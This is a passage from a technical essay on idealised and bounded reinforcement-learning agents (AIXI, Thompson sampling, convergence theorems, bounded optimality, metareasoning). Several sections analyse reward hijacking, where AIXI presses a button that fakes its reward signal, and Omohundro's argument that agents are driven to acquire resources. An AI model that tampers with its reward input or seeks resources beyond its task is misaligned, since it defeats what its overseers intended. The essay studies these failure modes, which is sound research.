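Laurent Orseau proved in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* (2010) and *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013) that AIXI fails to achieve this in some computable environments, because it eventually stops exploring.

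A small example shows how a perfect planner can stop too soon. Choosing left always earns 7 points. Choosing right earns nothing before some unknown round *k*, and 20 points in every round from *k* on. The agent assigns probability ½ to right never earning anything, ¼ to *k* = 1, ⅛ to *k* = 2 and so on, and it always plans ten rounds ahead.

The agent loses 7 points if a test of the right button fails, and gains at most 13 points in each of ten rounds, or 130 in total, if it succeeds. A test is therefore worthwhile only if the probability of success is above 7/137, or about 5.1%. If a test in round 5 fails, the probability that the right button will ever give 20 points is 1/33, or about 3%, so the agent never presses it again. Even if the button starts giving 20 points a round in round 6, the agent keeps getting 7 points a round forever.

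The agent calculated correctly, and more computation would only confirm its decision to stop. Its prior must divide a total probability of 1 among infinitely many values of *k*, so the probability left for late values eventually becomes too small to justify a test.

For some classes of environment, Bayesian planning is enough to reach optimal behaviour. Leike and Hutter mention ergodic Markov decision processes, where the current state determines what can happen next and no mistake is permanent. The Bayes-optimal agent becomes optimal in all of these processes if its planning horizon also grows without bound.

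### Thompson sampling keeps exploring

*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) proves that Thompson sampling, a different way of using the same beliefs, does converge. The agent picks one environment at random, with probabilities given by its current beliefs. It acts optimally for that environment until the end of its effective horizon, which is long enough to include nearly all the discounted reward, and then picks again.

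Under the dogmatic prior with ε = 0.1, suppose for simplicity that the alternative to ν is the true two-button machine. Each draw then has a 1 in 11 chance of selecting the true machine, so the agent needs 11 draws on average to select it. When it does, it presses right and finds that hell doesn't follow, whereas AIXI with the same beliefs never presses right.

The theorem requires only that the class of environments is countable and contains the true one, and that the agent gives each environment positive initial weight. The agent's expected loss then goes to zero, although Leike and colleagues give no rate and doubt that any exists for such broad classes. The agent may draw environments other than the true one, but these increasingly resemble it in whatever affects the agent's choices.

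The loss can go to zero in several senses:

| Type of asymptotic optimality | What goes to zero | Agent that achieves it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | The loss averaged over time, with probability 1 | BayesExp |
| In mean | The expected loss at each time | Thompson sampling |
| Strong | The loss at each time, with probability 1 | Inq |

AIXI achieves none of these in the class of all computable environments. Thompson sampling isn't strongly optimal because it never stops making occasional tests that lose reward, though they become rarer. Leike and colleagues left open whether any randomised policy could be strongly optimal. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) showed that one could in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent In General Environments*. Their agent, Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner (Inq), is strongly optimal in all computable environments if its planning horizon is bounded.

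An agent that must eventually match the best policy in every environment has to test dangerous actions, because one of them might lead to a large reward. If it falls into a trap where every action earns 0, it counts as optimal from then on, because all its actions are equally good. Leike and colleagues therefore also prove that Thompson sampling's average reward approaches that of the best informed policy, but only in environments that allow recovery from mistakes and only for some ways of discounting future rewards.

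The Bayes-optimal agent can also outperform Thompson sampling for a long time. In an example from Leike and colleagues, arm 1 of a gambling machine pays slightly less than 1 point, one of *n* other arms pays exactly 1, and the rest pay nothing. Suppose that *n* is 100, arm 1 pays 0.999 and the agent plays 100 times. The Bayes-optimal agent always pulls arm 1 and earns 0.1 points less than it would by always pulling the best arm. Thompson sampling searches for the best arm and earns about 50 points less. The two agents can have the same prior, the same reward function and unlimited computation but behave very differently, because the Bayes-optimal agent maximises expected reward under its prior, while Thompson sampling only has to do well eventually.

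### Reward as an input and utility over environments

AIXI's rewards are part of its percepts, so AIXI maximises the numbers that arrive on its input channel. Suppose the two-button machine drops coins into a box, and the agent's reward is the total shown on a screen. A third button makes the screen show 20 for the round while the box stays empty. Pressing right first earns 13 coins on average, but the third button gives a reward of 20, so AIXI presses it once it knows what it does. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* cites Ring and Orseau for the conclusion that AIXI would eventually turn to this kind of reward hijacking.

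Applying a utility function to the whole history of actions and observations only partly solves the problem. The programmer could penalise the third button, but the agent would still exploit any method of tampering the programmer had overlooked.

*A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI* therefore proposes a utility function that depends on the environment program *q* and the agent's actions. It moves the reward term inside AIXI's sum over programs and replaces it with *U*:

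$$a_k^{*}=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{x_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{x_m}\;\sum_{q:\,q(a_{1:m})=x_{1:m}}U(q,a_{1:m})\,2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

The function *U* can now run *q* with the chosen actions and count the coins in the box, so the third button is worth 0 whatever the screen shows. According to the post, this removes the danger that the agent will hack its own input.

That is true only if *U* can find the coins inside an arbitrary program. A program that predicts the percepts correctly may represent coins in an unfamiliar way, or not at all. Suppose a 10-bit program simulates a real box, while a 12-bit program only produces pictures of coins. If both always print the same percepts, no observation can distinguish them, and AIXI's weights stay at 80% and 20%. A plan that seems to earn 13 coins is worth 0.8 × 13 = 10.4. This agent relies on its prior even for questions that no experience could settle, whereas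 the original AIXI uses its prior only to predict percepts.

Infinite lifetimes create a second difficulty. In the post's example, the agent can choose *a* or *b* at each step. If it first chooses *b* at step *n*, its utility is 1 − 1/*n*, and if it never chooses *b*, its utility is 0. Choosing *b* at step 10 gives 0.9, but waiting until step 100 gives 0.99. Waiting always looks better, so an agent that maximises at every step waits forever and gets 0.

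The post offers two remedies. One is to require that *U* be continuous, so that the utilities of two action sequences approach each other as the sequences agree for more initial steps. Discounted sums of bounded rewards satisfy this. The other is for the agent to choose at the start a policy whose value is within ε of the best possible value, and then follow it permanently. With ε = 0.01, for example, it could commit to choosing *b* at step 200.

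### Can AIXI represent damage to itself?

*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't expect the game to damage their brain. Likewise, AIXI's formula assumes that the agent's policy stays the same whatever happens in the environment. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts this with a real agent, which is made of physical parts that its surroundings can alter.

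Bensinger (2014), in *The Problem with AIXI*, lists three signs of this separation: AIXI behaves as if it were immortal, has preferences only about its inputs, and doesn't consider improving itself. The standard example is an anvil that AIXI could drop on its own computer. A person who understands computers can infer that the anvil would stop the program from making any more choices. AIXI can't infer this directly because it considers only computable environments. AIXI itself is uncomputable, so none of those environments contains an exact AIXI.

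AIXItl is computable, so an environment could contain the computer that runs it. But AIXItl rates each candidate on the assumption that the candidate will choose every later action, so the rating doesn't account for an anvil that stops the computer from running the candidate.

AIXI can nevertheless represent some of the consequences of damage. One of its environments might give a reward of 0 forever after the anvil falls, and another might stop producing percepts. Leike and Hutter note that one can interpret the end of an environment as the agent's death. With the recursive value function, an agent that expects such an end expects no rewards after it, and so has a reason to avoid it. But AIXI has no way to derive the danger from the fact that its own choices are the output of that computer.

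A defender of AIXI in Bensinger's dialogue suggests teaching it through rewards. Trainers could lower the reward a little as the agent lifts the anvil, or raise it as the agent moves away from a volcano, so that it avoids these dangers without needing a concept of death. This seems workable for dangers that the trainers foresee and can approach gradually, but less so for new ones. Another reply is that no agent, even one that can model itself, can safely learn about a fatal action by trying it. That is correct, but an agent that understands its own hardware could sometimes predict the damage without trying the action.

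### Universal agents that model themselves

The most direct change to AIXI is to make it predict its own actions as well as its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter analyse such an agent, joint AIXI, which uses one universal distribution for the whole history. They test its predictions in a very simple environment, where the reward equals the agent's output, either 0 or 1. For some uncomputable sequences of actions, joint AIXI's distribution fails to learn this rule, although a person would notice it quickly.

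Rescaling the distribution so that the next symbol's probabilities always add up to 1 lets it learn every deterministic environment that keeps producing percepts, whatever actions the agent takes. Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether this extends to environments with random outcomes. They also don't know whether the original joint AIXI would ever choose the actions that mislead it, so the negative result doesn't show that the agent would behave badly.

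Wyeth and Hutter have more confidence in reflective AIXI, which uses a hypothetical reflective oracle. The oracle answers questions about programs that can consult the same oracle, and it may answer at random when a definite answer would lead to contradiction. This lets an agent's class of environments include ones that contain the agent itself. Some reflective oracles are limit computable, so reflective AIXI has a randomised anytime algorithm. No one has proved that exactly optimal AIXI has one, so in this case adding a self-model makes the ideal agent easier to approximate. But reflective AIXI still assumes unlimited computation, and Wyeth and Hutter say it is unclear how it would treat opportunities to improve itself.

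*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses reflective oracles to build universal agents that predict "universes", each containing both the agent and its surroundings. The agent can therefore treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do.

This changes the best action in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two agents each earn 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 5 and the other agent earns 0. An agent that treats its choice as independent of the other's always defects, because defecting earns more whatever the other does. If the agent instead believes the other will make the same choice with probability *p*, it expects 3*p* points from cooperating and *p* + 5(1 − *p*) from defecting, so cooperating is better if *p* is above 5/7, or about 71%. If the other agent is an exact copy, *p* is 1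 and the agent cooperates.

Meulemans and colleagues prove that a preference for short programs favours universes that contain similar agents, because one description can cover several such agents. They also prove that if each agent's class of universes includes the true one, the agents converge to an equilibrium in which each agent's policy is close to the best response to its own beliefs, including its estimate of how closely the other agents' choices match its own. Two agents with the same rewards and unlimited computation can therefore choose differently if they disagree about whether their own choices are evidence about what other agents will choose.

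## What does convergence imply about behaviour at a fixed budget?

Suppose an agent's model, prior and utility function *U* are fixed, and a theorem shows that its choices converge on the best action by *U* as its computing budget grows. The program we run has a fixed budget, such as 500 simulations, and belongs to a family of programs, one for each budget. The argument from the family applies the theorem to this program by assuming that we can describe any member by what the family converges on. This assumption has two problems. A family can converge whatever its low-budget members do, and one program can belong to several families that converge on different actions.

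### Replacing the first members of a family

Let *V_n* be the expected value of the action chosen by the program with budget *n*, and let *V** be the best attainable value. Convergence means that for every ε > 0 there is some budget *M* such that

$$V^{*}-V_n\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every } n\ge M.$$

For any number *N*, we can replace the first *N* programs with any others and the family still converges, because the condition holds for every budget above both *M* and *N*. So the theorem allows any behaviour at any particular budget.

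For example, a planner that converges on pressing right first on the two-button machine would still do so if we replaced its first 10³⁰ members with a program that always presses left. But a computer that ran 10¹⁸ simulations per second would need to think for about 32,000 years to reach an original member, and with any less time it would press left.

The replaced programs can still belong with the others, even though the argument from the family requires all the members to share their code. A programmer can add one line to the planner: if the budget is at most 10³⁰, press left. Every member then has the same code and differs only in its budget.

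A converging algorithm can also perform badly for a long time without being designed to. Standard UCT needs more than 10⁷⁵⁰⁰ simulations to reach the end of the 16-step corridor even once. Most planners probably do much better than this on most problems. The replacement argument shows only that we need some reason other than convergence to expect this, such as experiments or a stronger theorem.

A known convergence rate limits which programs can be substituted at a given budget. If a theorem guarantees that the loss after 500 simulations is at most 2 points, it rules out "always press left" at that budget, because that program loses 6. But if the bound at 500 simulations is larger than the largest possible loss, as it often is for BRUE and UCT, any program satisfies it. A certificate applies to a single run, so it covers the program that produced it regardless of how the other programs in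 the family behave.

### One program in several families

A planner that runs 500 simulations with a reward function *R* belongs to the obvious family of planners that all use *R*. It also belongs to a family whose members use *R* up to 500 simulations and some other reward *R′* beyond that. Let *R* be the usual payoffs of the two-button machine, and let *R′* give 1 point for each press of the left button. As the number of simulations increases, the first family converges on pressing right first, and the second converges on pressing left twice.

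The program that runs 500 simulations is the same in both families. If we describe a program by what its family converges on, this one maximises both *R* and *R′*, even though the two require different first presses.

The family with the switch is contrived, but ordinary engineering produces a similar choice. The agent in the earlier example gives a weight of only 1/10 to the true model of the machine and plans to the end of each round. If its owner uses a faster computer to run more simulations, the agent settles on left, which it values at 7 points against 6.7 for right. If the owner also extends the horizon to three rounds, the agent settles on right, at 21.3 points against 21. Both are normal ways to use extra computation, and both keep the same reward function. What counts as the limit of the agent's present program therefore depends on which one the owner chooses.

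### What could single out one family?

The most natural answer is the program's code. The family that switches to *R′* needs an extra line, and a running program without that line isn't strictly a member. This counts in favour of *R*. However, a compiler that knows the budget is 500 may delete a branch that can never run, so that the two programs differ only in their source code and compile to identical machine code.

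Real code also tends to differ from the algorithm in the theorem. Suppose the planner stores its visit counts in 16 bits, so that a count of 65,535 is followed by 0. If it runs a million simulations, it may never settle on the best action. The theorem applies to an idealised version with unlimited counters. To treat the real planner as an instance of that version, we have to regard the counter size as incidental and the reward function as essential. That seems reasonable, but it is a judgement about the code and doesn't follow from any convergence theorem.

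The utility slot gives a clearer answer in the first example. At 500 simulations, the slot contains *R* in both families, and *R′* appears only in programs that aren't running. But if we say that the program pursues *R* because *R* is in the slot, we don't need the limit. The slot also can't settle the case of the faster computer, because its contents stay the same whether we add simulations or extend the horizon.

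The designer's intention usually favours *R* too. We can learn from it what the program is for, but a program can fail to do what its designer intended. If a programmer types a minus sign by mistake, the planner converges on the button with no payoff after every lamp. A program produced by training may also have a structure that nobody intended.

The last candidate is how people would in fact scale the program up. This is the right question for forecasting, because the first family describes the owner's future systems if the owner will keep *R* as the budget grows, and the second describes them if the owner plans to switch to *R′*. It works less well as a description of the present program. Two people might run identical copies on identical computers with different plans for next year, and it would be odd to say that the copies already maximise different things.

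### What a guarantee about value leaves open

An ε-optimality guarantee avoids the replacement argument because it applies to the program at its actual budget. Suppose the two best actions are worth 0.500 and 0.498, and the planner is guaranteed to choose an action within ε = 0.01 of the best. It could then choose either of these two, but not an action worth 0.48.

An agent that makes many decisions can lose a little on each of them. Suppose that after every history, the agent's action is within ε of the best action, assuming optimal behaviour afterwards. Its first choice then loses at most ε. Its second also loses at most ε, but discounting multiplies this by γ, and so on. The total loss is therefore at most

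$$\varepsilon+\gamma\varepsilon+\gamma^{2}\varepsilon+\cdots=\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the bound ε/(1 − γ) is 0.01/0.01 = 1. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the largest possible discounted total is 100, so the agent loses at most 1% of it. No smaller bound is correct in general, because an agent that can earn 0.50 in every cycle but always takes 0.49 ends up with 49 instead of 50, a loss of exactly 1.

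*How Does an Approximate Model Help in Reinforcement Learning?* (2019) proves the same result in reverse. The total loss stays below ε if every action is within ε(1 − γ) of the best. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, for example, actions within 0.0001 of the best keep the total loss to at most 0.01. The condition has to hold in every situation the agent may reach, and Kearns and colleagues prove that it does for sparse sampling.

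Planners often estimate the value of each action and take the one with the highest estimate. If every estimate is within 0.005 of the true value, the chosen action is within 0.01 of the best, and the bound above applies. Singh and Yee (1994) derive a bound of this kind for agents that learn an approximate value function in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, showing that small errors in the estimates can't produce arbitrarily bad performance.

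These guarantees are about value, and they may constrain the agent's behaviour very little. Suppose a delivery robot's utility function counts only speed. The direct route crosses a flower bed and is worth 0.500, while the path around it is worth 0.498. A guarantee with ε = 0.01 ensures that deliveries will be nearly as fast as possible, but it allows either route, so it doesn't determine whether the flowers survive. If the robot faces this choice 100 times, the guarantee permits all 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) sequences of routes. With γ = 0.99, even the slowest sequence loses less than 0.2 in total.

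Maximising *U* exactly usually restricts where an agent goes much more than coming within ε of the maximum does. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) compares the patterns of states that different policies visit. If the reward function is drawn at random from a continuous distribution, then with probability 1 only one such pattern is optimal, but many may be ε-optimal.

A value guarantee determines the action when the gap between the best action and the next best is larger than ε. On the two-button machine, the gap for the first press is 6 points, so any ε below 6 forces the planner to press right. The robot's gap is 0.002, so its planner needs an ε below 0.002, which can take far more computation. If each simulation either succeeds or fails, and succeeds about half the time, the planner needs around 500,000 simulations of each route to make the gap two standard errors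 wide. For a gap of 0.1, it would need about 200 of each.

The guarantee doesn't identify a single utility function either. A robot that always goes around the flowers is ε-optimal for speed and exactly optimal for a utility function that adds 0.003 for sparing them. Someone who knows only that the robot comes within 0.01 of the fastest delivery can't tell which of the two utility functions it pursues.

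### The case for the limit as a guide

Defenders of ideal agents mostly don't claim that convergence determines what a finite program does. Hutter treats AIXI as a gold standard that researchers can derive practical agents from and compare them against. Veness and colleagues built one such agent, MC-AIXI, using AIXI's formula to identify which parts it needed and what each part should calculate.

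*Unbounded analysis* uses the history of chess to explain a related methodology associated with the AI alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. In 1836, Edgar Allan Poe argued correctly that the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, hid a human player. But he also argued that no machine could play chess, because one move doesn't follow from another by necessity as the steps of a calculation do. Poe lacked the idea of searching a tree of possible moves, which Claude Shannon used in 1950 to describe a program that would play perfect chess by searching the whole tree. No computer could run that program, but describing it clarified the problem a practical chess program has to solve.

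The argument is that anyone who can't write a program for a task, even with unlimited computing power, is confused about the task. Trying to write one exposes vague terms. A designer might propose an agent that always picks the move with the highest "ideal goodness", then find that no code could calculate it. According to the article, AIXI was the first complete specification of an unbounded agent separated from its environment, and it made it possible to state precisely how an agent's values could go wrong.

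*Unbounded analysis* also describes two ways the method can fail. Mistakes are easier to miss because nobody can run the code, and researchers can simplify away the difficulty they wanted to study. For example, to study how an agent might safely build a successor, researchers could let the agent simulate the successor exactly. But then the agent has to be larger than its successor, which removes the original question of how to trust a mind that it can't fully simulate.

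This is a good defence of studying limits, but it doesn't justify inferring a finite program's behaviour from the limit. According to the article, 47 years passed between Shannon's paper and Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov, and the victory required new ideas such as alpha-beta pruning. Deep Blue's designers were trying to approximate perfect search, but we can't use perfect search to predict which move Deep Blue would make in a position it couldn't search to the end.

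Omohundro (2013), in *Autonomous systems will be approximately rational*, argues that designers of finite systems will build the closest approximation to expected utility maximisation that the hardware allows. His example is a missile defence system that needs two interceptors, at $50,000 each, to stop one missile. Some incoming missiles will land harmlessly in a field, so the system has to weigh the expected harm against the cost of interception. If its choices fit no utility function, it must sometimes act inconsistently, and with lives at stake its designers have strong reasons to avoid that.

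Omohundro calls such systems "rationally shaped", meaning they approximate the fully rational action as well as their resources permit. As resources increase, he expects their architecture to progress from fixed responses through learning and deliberation to full rationality. In the two-button machine, for example, a program too small to use the lamp's colour does best by pressing right and then left, for an average of 10 points, while a program with room for the colour can earn 13.

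This condition requires every member of the family to be the best program for its budget, so it is much stronger than convergence, and the replacement argument doesn't apply to it. But few real planners meet it. With one simulation of each button, ρUCT presses left first 75% of the time and averages 8.5 points, less than the tiny program that ignores the lamp.

Omohundro also argues that weak systems will be driven to acquire resources until they can act on their motivations, so their motivations need to be harmless from the start. The conclusion is sensible advice when a program's owner will scale it up with the same utility function. But whether the program has this drive depends on its design. A planner that looks two presses ahead won't seek a faster processor whose benefit comes in round ten, and it can't value extra simulations unless its model links them to reward. In that case, any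 drive to add resources comes from the owner.

### The case against

Philosophers face a similar problem with people, who don't have unlimited time to think either. In *Minimal Rationality*, Cherniak (1981) objects to theories on which an agent would take every action that seems appropriate given its beliefs and desires. Every real agent has fixed limits on its time and cognitive capacity, which he calls the finitary predicament, and so would a creature that could use the whole galaxy's resources until the heat death of the universe.

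Cherniak also rejects the reply that people at least approximate the ideal. Economists sometimes compare utility maximisation to the ideal gas laws, which fit real gases well enough. Cherniak answers that if finding the best action requires solving a problem as hard as Goldbach's conjecture, an unsolved question about prime numbers, a person is not significantly more likely than chance to choose it. For many decisions, he thinks a better comparison is phlogiston, a substance that chemists once wrongly believed was released by fire. Nau's program for Pearl's game similarly did no better than chance when it searched 12 moves ahead.

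Cherniak's alternative is a minimal condition, under which an agent with given beliefs and desires must attempt some of the actions that seem appropriate but need not attempt all of them. It must also avoid enough of the inappropriate ones, because a creature that acted at random would eventually do some appropriate things by luck. To predict what the agent will do, we also need to know which inferences are easy for it and which beliefs it will recall. For a planner, the equivalent would be a record of which decisions it gets right at its budget.

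On Cherniak's view, an agent can have desires without being close to ideal. A planner limited to 500 simulations could therefore still count as pursuing *U* based on what it does with those simulations, regardless of what it would do with unlimited compute.

Whether an idealisation misleads depends on what it removes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* describes the common comparison with physics, where introductory models leave out friction and later models add it back. It objects that philosophers often treat results about ideal agents as final, without making the later correction. Hooker (1994), in *Idealisation, naturalism, and rationality*, distinguishes reversible simplifications, which change only quantities, from degenerate ones, which can't be undone. Assuming unlimited computation seems to involve both kinds. It shrinks a planner's estimation errors,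 which is a change of quantity, but it also makes the rollout policy and the search order irrelevant, and these largely determine what the planner does when time is short.

Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, call a system calculatively rational if it eventually returns what would have been the right choice when it started thinking. A chess program can have this property and still take 10⁵⁰ times too long to move. Their formal description of an agent includes what it does at every moment, even if it does nothing while it thinks, so a program that deliberates past its deadline counts as having failed to act.

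They propose judging programs instead of choices. Let *L_M* be the set of programs that a machine *M* can run. A bounded-optimal program for an environment *E* is

$$l^{*}=\arg\max_{l\in L_M}V(l,M,E),$$

where *V* is the utility of what happens when the machine runs program *l* in that environment. The maximum covers all programs that the machine can run, so some program always attains it if the set is finite. Russell and Subramanian suspect, though they say they have no proof, that simple calculatively rational designs may be poor starting points for finding it.

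On the two-button machine, one bounded-optimal program follows a fixed rule: press right, then press left if the lamp is green and right if it is red. It averages 13 points without running any simulations. It contains no utility function, so it would keep following the same rule if someone changed the payoffs. A program that read the payoffs would do better in an environment where they varied from round to round, but here the fixed rule gets more utility than ρUCT, which does contain a utility function. Belonging to a convergent family therefore doesn't determine how well a program does at its budget, and a program can do well without belonging to one.

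*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) raises a different difficulty, which is that an agent's policy does not determine its reward function. The paper separates an agent into a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which turns a reward function into a policy. An observer who knows the agent's policy π completely still has to find a pair with *p*(*R*) = π. The paper's first theorem states that for any policy π and any reward function *R*, some planner satisfies this equation. The proof uses the planner that returns π for every reward function.

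Several pairs fit the best policy on the two-button machine:

- A perfect planner with the real payoffs.
- A planner that always chooses the worst action, with the payoffs reversed.
- A planner that ignores its reward function, with any payoffs at all.
- A planner that looks only at the next reward, with 1 point for each action the policy takes and 0 for every other action.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest pair doesn't work in any reasonable programming language. The last two pairs are easy to construct from the policy alone (with every payoff set to 0 for the planner that ignores them), so they are among the simplest that fit. The second pair comes from reversing both the planner and the reward in the first, which adds almost nothing to the length of the description. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a realistic account of human preferences and biases is more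 complicated than the degenerate pairs, so a preference for simplicity would count against it. A mistake could also lead to a large loss, because whatever a helper does, some reward function that fits the observations makes its loss at least half the largest possible.

They conclude that observation alone can't establish what counts as approximately rational behaviour, so an observer has to add assumptions about it. Their result applies to someone who knows only the policy, whereas an engineer with the planner's code knows more and can experiment with it.

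### Exchanging the contents of the slot

One experiment is to replace the program's utility function, keep the budget the same and see whether the behaviour changes to suit the new function. If it does, the proposal goes, we can say that the program pursues whatever utility function it is given, without referring to the limit of increasing compute. The engineer running this experiment sees the planner's output for many known reward functions, whereas Armstrong and Mindermann's observer sees it for only one unknown reward function. The experiment exposes a planner that ignores its reward function, because its behaviour doesn't change, and one that always chooses the worst action, because its behaviour changes in the wrong direction.

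A simple way to measure "suits" for this test is to compare how well the program scores under *U* when the slot contains *U* with how well it scores under *U* when the slot contains something else. The table below does this for ρUCT with random rollouts on the two-button machine. The planner plans again after seeing the lamp, and simulating each button once is then enough to find the better second press.

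| Simulations of each button | Contents of the slot | Chance of pressing right first | Average score by the original payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original payoffs | 25% | 8.5 |
| 1 | Reversed payoffs | 75% | 1.75 |
| Unlimited | Original payoffs | 100% | 13 |
| Unlimited | Reversed payoffs | 100% | 0 |

Even with one simulation of each button, the planner passes by total score, earning 8.5 points with the original payoffs in the slot and 1.75 with the reversed ones. But although Right is the better first press by the original payoffs, the planner chooses it less often when the slot contains those payoffs than when it contains the reversed ones. The slot controls only the second press properly, so at this budget it would be accurate to say that the planner pursues the original payoffs with its second press, but misleading to say so of its first.

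A change in behaviour is also not enough. Judged only by the first press, behaviour changes a lot with one simulation of each button and not at all with unlimited simulations, even though only the unlimited planner maximises perfectly in both cases. The test therefore has to score outcomes by each utility function, or use functions whose best actions are visibly different.

It also needs a control. Multiplying a reward function by a positive number doesn't change which behaviour is best, as Armstrong and Mindermann note, but it can change what a finite planner does. If a programmer multiplies all the payoffs by 10 and forgets to adjust the assumed range, ρUCT behaves as if its exploration constant were ten times smaller, which in the earlier example made it neglect the right button for hundreds of simulations. An engineer who saw that difference might wrongly conclude that the planner's goal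 had changed.

Other parts of the program can encode preferences too. Suppose training has given the planner a rollout policy that always makes the best second press by the original payoffs. With one simulation of each button, the planner's first press is the right button half the time, whether the slot contains the original payoffs or the reversed ones, because the rollouts still follow the original payoffs. With enough simulations, the search tree replaces the rollouts, and the payoffs in the slot determine the first press.

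A program can also pass by memorising the test. It might store answers for the original and reversed payoffs and press left for everything else. The two-button machine allows only six plans, two that start with left and four that start with right, so an engineer could try one utility function favouring each plan. For a planner that looks 20 cycles ahead, nobody could try every plan this way, and the engineer would have to read the code or rely on a sample of utility functions.

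Passing the test supports only the claim that, at this budget and for the utility functions tried, the function in the slot steers some of the program's choices towards outcomes that score well under that function. We still have to decide how many choices it must steer, and how well the outcomes must score, before we call the program a maximiser, much as Armstrong and Mindermann's observer has to add assumptions about rationality. Failing the test means less for a program that has no slot, such as an image classifier, because there is nothing to exchange.

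The claim also applies only to the tested budget. With 500 simulations, the planner gives the same results whether its owner will keep *R* or switch to *R′* at 501. To find out what it will do with 50,000 simulations, an engineer has to repeat the test at that budget, or combine a guarantee that covers it with knowledge of which reward function the owner will use.

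## When should an agent stop thinking and act?

The budgets discussed so far, such as 500 simulations, came from outside the agent, but many agents can set their own by deciding when to stop. Metareasoning is the process of choosing which computations to perform and when to stop and act. Its basic principle is that an agent should keep thinking only while the expected improvement in its decision outweighs the time and compute that more thinking would use.

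The idea of using decision theory to choose computations is older than anytime algorithms. According to *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012), James Matheson showed in 1968 that decision theory could be applied this way, and the statistician I. J. Good independently proposed using it to control search in chess. Schut and Wooldridge, in *The control of reasoning in resource-bounded agents*, compare two later approaches. Dean and Boddy's scheduler divides time among a fixed set of procedures, while Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald's agent chooses at every moment between deliberating and acting.

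### The value of a computation

Russell and Wefald's central quantity is the value of computation. Let *b* be the agent's current beliefs, and let *U*(*a* | *b*) be the expected utility of action *a* under those beliefs. A computation *c* changes the beliefs to *b′*, which the agent can't predict exactly. If the agent acts immediately afterwards, the value of *c* is

$$\mathrm{VOC}(c,b)=\mathbb{E}_{b'}\!\left[\max_a U(a\mid b')\right]-\max_a U(a\mid b)-\mathrm{cost}(c).$$

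The first term is the utility the agent expects if it thinks and then acts, and the second is the utility it expects if it acts now. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues, 2024) gives the resulting rule, which is to perform the computation with the highest value and to act when none has a positive value.

For example, an agent knows that the left button earns 7 points and estimates that the right one earns 6. Running a simulation deducts 1 point from the agent's score and will change its estimate for the right button to either 10 or 2, with equal probability. If the new estimate is 10, the agent will press right, and otherwise it will press left for 7. It therefore expects to earn ½ × 10 + ½ × 7 = 8.5 points from the button it presses after the simulation, so the value of the simulation is 8.5 − 7 − 1 = 0.5 points.

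Now suppose the simulation can only change the estimate to 6.5 or 5.5. The agent would learn something about the right button, but it would press left either way. The benefit is 0 and the value of the simulation is −1, so the agent should press left at once.

Russell (2013), in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, expresses the same point for game-playing programs. (Russell wrote the paper around 1990, and 2013 is the date of its online copy.) If α is the value of the move that currently looks best, and *p*(*x*) is the probability density of another move's value after a computation, the expected benefit of that computation is

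$$\int_{\alpha}^{\infty}p(x)\,(x-\alpha)\,dx.$$

New values below α contribute nothing because they don't change the choice. A program can therefore ignore any position whose value, however surprising, couldn't change which first move looks best.

The benefit in these formulas is never negative because they assume that the agent weighs new evidence correctly. The game programs that chose worse moves when they searched deeper did not weigh it correctly.

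### Why looking one step ahead stops too early

The formula above assumes that the agent acts right after the computation. *Learning to select computations* (2017) gives the full definition, in which the agent performs *c* and then keeps computing for as long as that is worthwhile. The value of *c* is the expected improvement from the whole sequence of computations minus their total cost. Calculating this can take more work than the original decision, so practical agents often use the one-step formula and stop when no single computation has a positive value. Researchers call this rule myopic.

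A version of the two-button machine shows what can go wrong. The agent knows that left earns 7 points, but it hasn't yet calculated how much the best second press after right earns under each of the lamp's two equally likely colours. It believes that each amount is equally likely to be 9 or 0 points, independently of the other. Calculating the amount for one colour reduces the agent's score by 0.1 points.

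| What the agent has calculated | Estimate for right | Better first press |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.5 | Left |
| One colour earns 9 | 6.75 | Left |
| Both colours earn 9 | 9 | Right |

No single calculation can raise the estimate for right above 7, so under the one-step rule each calculation is worth −0.1 and the agent presses left. But the agent could calculate green first, and then red if green turns out to earn 9. With probability ¼ it would find that both earn 9 and gain 2 points by pressing right, for an average gain of 0.5. The first calculation always takes 0.1 points off the score and the second is needed half the time, so the average deduction is 0.15 and the plan is worth 0.35 points more than stopping at once.

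Hay and colleagues prove that the one-step rule may stop too early but never too late, because whenever it performs a computation, the optimal policy also performs one. They also prove that stopping is optimal if the rule would stop now and in every situation that further computation could lead to. The example does not meet this condition, because the rule would continue if the agent learned that green earns 9.

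Russell and Wefald, in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, acknowledged that the one-step assumption does not hold in general, but a program based on it still beat standard alpha-beta search at the board game Othello. Russell later refined the program to evaluate single moves instead of all the moves from a position at once. Against alpha-beta search to depth 2, the new version won 8 of 16 games and examined about 9,300 positions, while alpha-beta examined 44,900. Against depth 6, it won 6 of 8 games and examined about 76,000 positions, while alpha-beta examined 4.6 million. The sixtyfold saving in positions against depth 6 is more informative than the number of wins, because there were very few games and Russell had adjusted the program's cost of time so that it would play at least as well as each opponent.

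### Monitoring an anytime algorithm

An agent that runs a single anytime algorithm only has to decide when to interrupt it, not which computation to run. It could fix the running time beforehand, using the algorithm's performance profile. But runs vary, and an agent that checks its progress can stop early when a run goes well.

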